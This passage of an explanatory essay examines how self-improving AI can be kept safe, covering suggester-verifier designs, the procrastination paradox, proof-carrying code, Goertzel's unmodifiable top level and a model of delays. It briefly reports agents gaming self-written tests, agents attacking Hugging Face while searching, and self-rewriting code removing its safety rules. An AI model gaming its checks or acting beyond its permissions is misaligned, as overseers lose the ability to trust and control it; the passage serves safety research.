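2. The suggester, which can be any program and need not be trustworthy, proposes an action a with a proof in the theory T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). Here EU is the expected utility of taking an action after an observation.
3. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes a. If it is invalid or missing, the agent takes the fallback action f(o).

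The agent therefore takes either the fallback action or an action with a proof that it is at least as good. If T proves only true statements, the agent never does worse than the fallback policy, as measured by EU. Because the theorem holds for every possible suggester, any change to the suggester preserves this guarantee. A change belongs to this safe class if it touches only the suggester's code, and any series of such changes also belongs to it.

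In current AI provers, a coding agent can search for proofs by any method, and developers can replace it with a better one at any time, because a small proof checker determines which proofs are accepted. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) similarly separates an AI that changes itself from the gate that decides which changes to adopt, and the AI cannot edit the gate. An exhaustive check of all 72 inputs the gate can receive confirmed five properties, including that any adopted change can be undone in one step. With this gate in place, a small model's accuracy on new questions rose from 20 to 70 percent. The exhaustive check covers only the gate's decisions, and the rest of the evidence comes from tests.

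The class of self-modifications that can be shown safe in advance has to exclude changes to the verifier. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that agents that write their own tests can score better on them without improving the policy they deploy, for instance because the tests share the policy's errors.

A fixed verifier also limits the benefit of better search, which helps an AI find solutions faster but does not change which solutions the verifier accepts. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) compared 36,864 pairs of runs of an agent that repairs small programs. With feedback about why an attempt had failed, the agent called the verifier fewer times but could not solve a wider range of tasks. When a change of permissions let the agent solve a new task, a proof showed that no program could have solved it under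 the old permissions.

The guarantee fails if EU poorly describes what people want, since a stronger suggester is then more likely to find an action with a valid proof and terrible results. It also requires that the suggester affect the world only through its proposals. A suggester that can reach the internet while it searches can do harm before it submits any proof, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

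Extending the class to new verifiers brings back the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can postpone its goal forever if its designers simply add an axiom that lets it trust successors using the same theory. In their example, the agent's goal is for someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons that waiting is fine because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without the extra axiom cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

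Leaving the verifier unchanged also has a drawback, as an example from Weaver shows. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that reasons in exactly the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved a theorem. The machine cannot act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though the result is predictable. If a short argument shows that a proof exists, but the proof itself is too long to check, the machine can never act. Designers can let the machine act on a proof that a proof exists, but they have to make and justify that decision themselves.

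### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. A program's supplier proves that it obeys a stated policy, such as never writing outside its own memory, and the recipient only runs a small checker on the proof. A single theorem, that the checker is sound, guarantees that every program that passes obeys the policy. Necula and Lee demonstrated the method on short programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine.

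Checking a proof that a change is safe is easy, but somebody has to find the proof first. Proof-carrying code moves that work from the recipient of the code to its supplier. An AI that rewrites itself is both, so the method saves time only for changes whose proofs a program can generate automatically. Programs can often generate proofs of memory safety, but not proofs about goals.

A policy that works for single programs may also fail when several programs run together. Suppose the policy is "never send data from a private file over the network". One program has no network access, but it reads private files and writes summaries into a shared folder. Another never opens a private file, but it sends everything in the shared folder to a remote server. Each has a valid proof that it follows the policy, yet together they send private data to the server. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*,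 raises the same concern about AI made of many narrow specialists, where safe components can form a risky system. Stating the policy for the whole system solves this problem but makes every proof harder.

### Learning facts under a fixed goal

Most of what an AI learns seems to leave its goals alone. It discovers that a road has closed, changes its route and still wants to reach the same place. A theorem that Good published in 1967 supports this for an ideal agent that keeps its utility function U and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If an observation o costs nothing, then

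E[max over a of E(U | a, o)] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

The theorem compares observing before choosing with choosing blindly. If exactly one of two roads is open, each with a 50 percent chance, and arriving is worth 10, a blind choice has an expected value of 5 and an informed one has an expected value of 10. The agent never expects to lose by observing first, and it can apply the theorem again before every new observation.

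For example, a chess program that adds an endgame table plays better, and its goal is still to win. These tables list the exact outcome of every position with up to seven pieces, and programs compute the entries by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

The theorem measures success by the agent's own utility function, so it gives no protection against a badly worded goal. An agent with such a goal can do as much damage by learning where the complaint form is stored as by gaining a faster computer. The theorem also assumes that the agent interprets evidence correctly and that new facts fit its existing model of the world, which would not hold in an ontological crisis. Finally, it requires beliefs and goals to be separate, but retraining a neural network can change both at once. Even written notes can alter behaviour that looked fixed. For example, notes on strategies for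 fixing bugs made a coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Drexler suggests limiting what a system can learn. Developers would start with a very compact learner that knows no language, history or biology, and teach it only what its task requires. After each task, they could restore an earlier copy so that the system keeps nothing from the task, or let it keep only products such as theorems and circuit designs. These limits narrow the range of possible self-improvements to one that people can inspect. Drexler concedes that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge about the world.

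### A top level that nothing may rewrite

Designers can keep the part of the system that holds the goal and chooses successors unchanged, and leave everything below it open to change, instead of sorting changes one by one. Goertzel (2010) proposed such a design in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, seven months before he rejected the "Scary Idea". The name comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals.

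| Part | Task | May the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future, from outside the system | No |
| Tester | Measures how well a predictor would have done on past data | No |
| Metaprogram | Chooses the best parts found so far and divides up computing time | No |
| Predictor | Estimates what a candidate program would lead to | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
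| Operating program | Controls the system's actions | Yes |

The goal would include keeping this arrangement. Goertzel conjectured that one can then prove that the system will maintain its architecture while it pursues the goal, as long as the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He completed only part of a proof. He expected that keeping a formal goal would not be very hard under these restrictions, and that the really hard problem was making a goal evaluator that stays faithful to the spirit of the goal as the world changes.

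The design can fail even if the fixed parts work as intended. The tester scores predictors on past data. A new predictor may match the whole record and still be wrong about an action the system has never taken, such as shutting down a power station. The metaprogram would then install an operating program that takes an action predicted to go well but that ends in disaster. To rule this out, the theorem would need an assumption about how well predictions carry over to new situations, and that assumption would be much stronger than the two Goertzel listed.

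Designers also have to put the fixed level somewhere the AI cannot modify it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, in its model of programs that can rewrite all of their own source code, that no safety rule inside that code is permanently safe, because the code that enforces the rule can be rewritten too. Unconditional protection has to come from outside the code, for example from hardware or an institution. In Goertzel's design, the goal evaluator is already external, but the metaprogram and the tester would need the same protection.

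Some researchers would go further and build powerful AI from algorithms that people understand, without extensive self-modification. Yudkowsky called this a known-algorithm, non-self-improving design. It is the easiest case to prove things about because it permits few changes beyond learning. But nobody knows how to build such a system that is as capable as current ones, and a fixed algorithm may not be enough. Neural-network training is a fixed procedure that adjusts weights, and the resulting network may still have goals that nobody chose.

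### How much time a safe class saves

In the basic rate formula, every change waits for a proof attempt. Now let a share s of the changes belong to a safe class, with the same share among the good changes as among all those the project tries. Only the share 1 − s needs checking, so the average time per change is t + (1 − s)v. The project adopts every good change in the safe class and the provable share a of the others. Relative to the rival, its rate of improvement is

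(s + (1 − s)a)t / (t + (1 − s)v)

With s = 0.6, a = 0.5 and v = t, this is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. The careful project needs 42 months to match 24 months of the rival's progress. Without a safe class, it would need 96 months.

The formula counts every good change as equally valuable. This implies that the project could keep up with its rival completely by looking only for safe changes, which is true only if safe changes never run out and are worth as much as the others. The table relaxes the assumption of equal value, again using invented numbers. In the middle column, each good change outside the safe class is worth ten times as much as one inside it. In the last column, those more valuable changes also have no proofs, so the project skips them and spends no time on checking.

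| Share in the safe class | All changes equal | Others worth ten times as much | Others worth ten times as much and unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 months | 96 months | never |
| 30% | 63 months | 78 months | 584 months |
| 60% | 42 months | 59 months | 184 months |
| 90% | 28 months | 36 months | 51 months |

A safe class that contains most of the changes but little of their value leaves the project far behind.

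### Whether the safe share includes the important improvements

The last column is probably the most realistic for today's systems. The changes that people can show safe in advance are mainly faster ways to do the same computation. Retraining, new architectures and new concepts have brought much larger gains, but each changes behaviour in ways no existing theorem covers.

Small gains might still add up. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides self-improvement into hardware, learning, code and goals, with around 30 sublevels. Returns diminish at each level, but improvements at different levels may multiply, and Turchin argues that they could produce a mild form of superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement. If every sublevel gave a 1.2-fold improvement, the total would be about 237-fold. But his levels include changes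 to goals and the acquisition of resources, which nobody should treat as safe. If only ten sublevels were safe, the total would be about 6-fold.

Whether a change belongs to a safe class also depends on the system around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts at fixing a bug and pick the best, which changes its behaviour and so is not a meaning-preserving rewrite. If the agent could deliver a repair only with a proof that the repaired program meets its specification, the change would count as an improvement to the suggester, and the theorem of Fallenstein and Soares would cover it. The theorem would also cover retraining the agent's network, as long as the network stayed confined and the verifier did not change. Nearly all self-improvement could be safe in this sense in mathematics, chip design and verified software, where a program can check the answer, but very little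 would be for work such as running a company or advising a government, where nobody can write the specification.

Better proof-finding is one of the improvements within reach of this method, and it would shorten the delay itself by reducing v and raising a for every change that has a formal specification. If v fell to a tenth of t and a rose to 0.7, a project with s = 0.6 and equally valuable changes would need about 28 months instead of 42. A better prover would not help with retraining outside such a design until somebody could state what the retrained network has to preserve.
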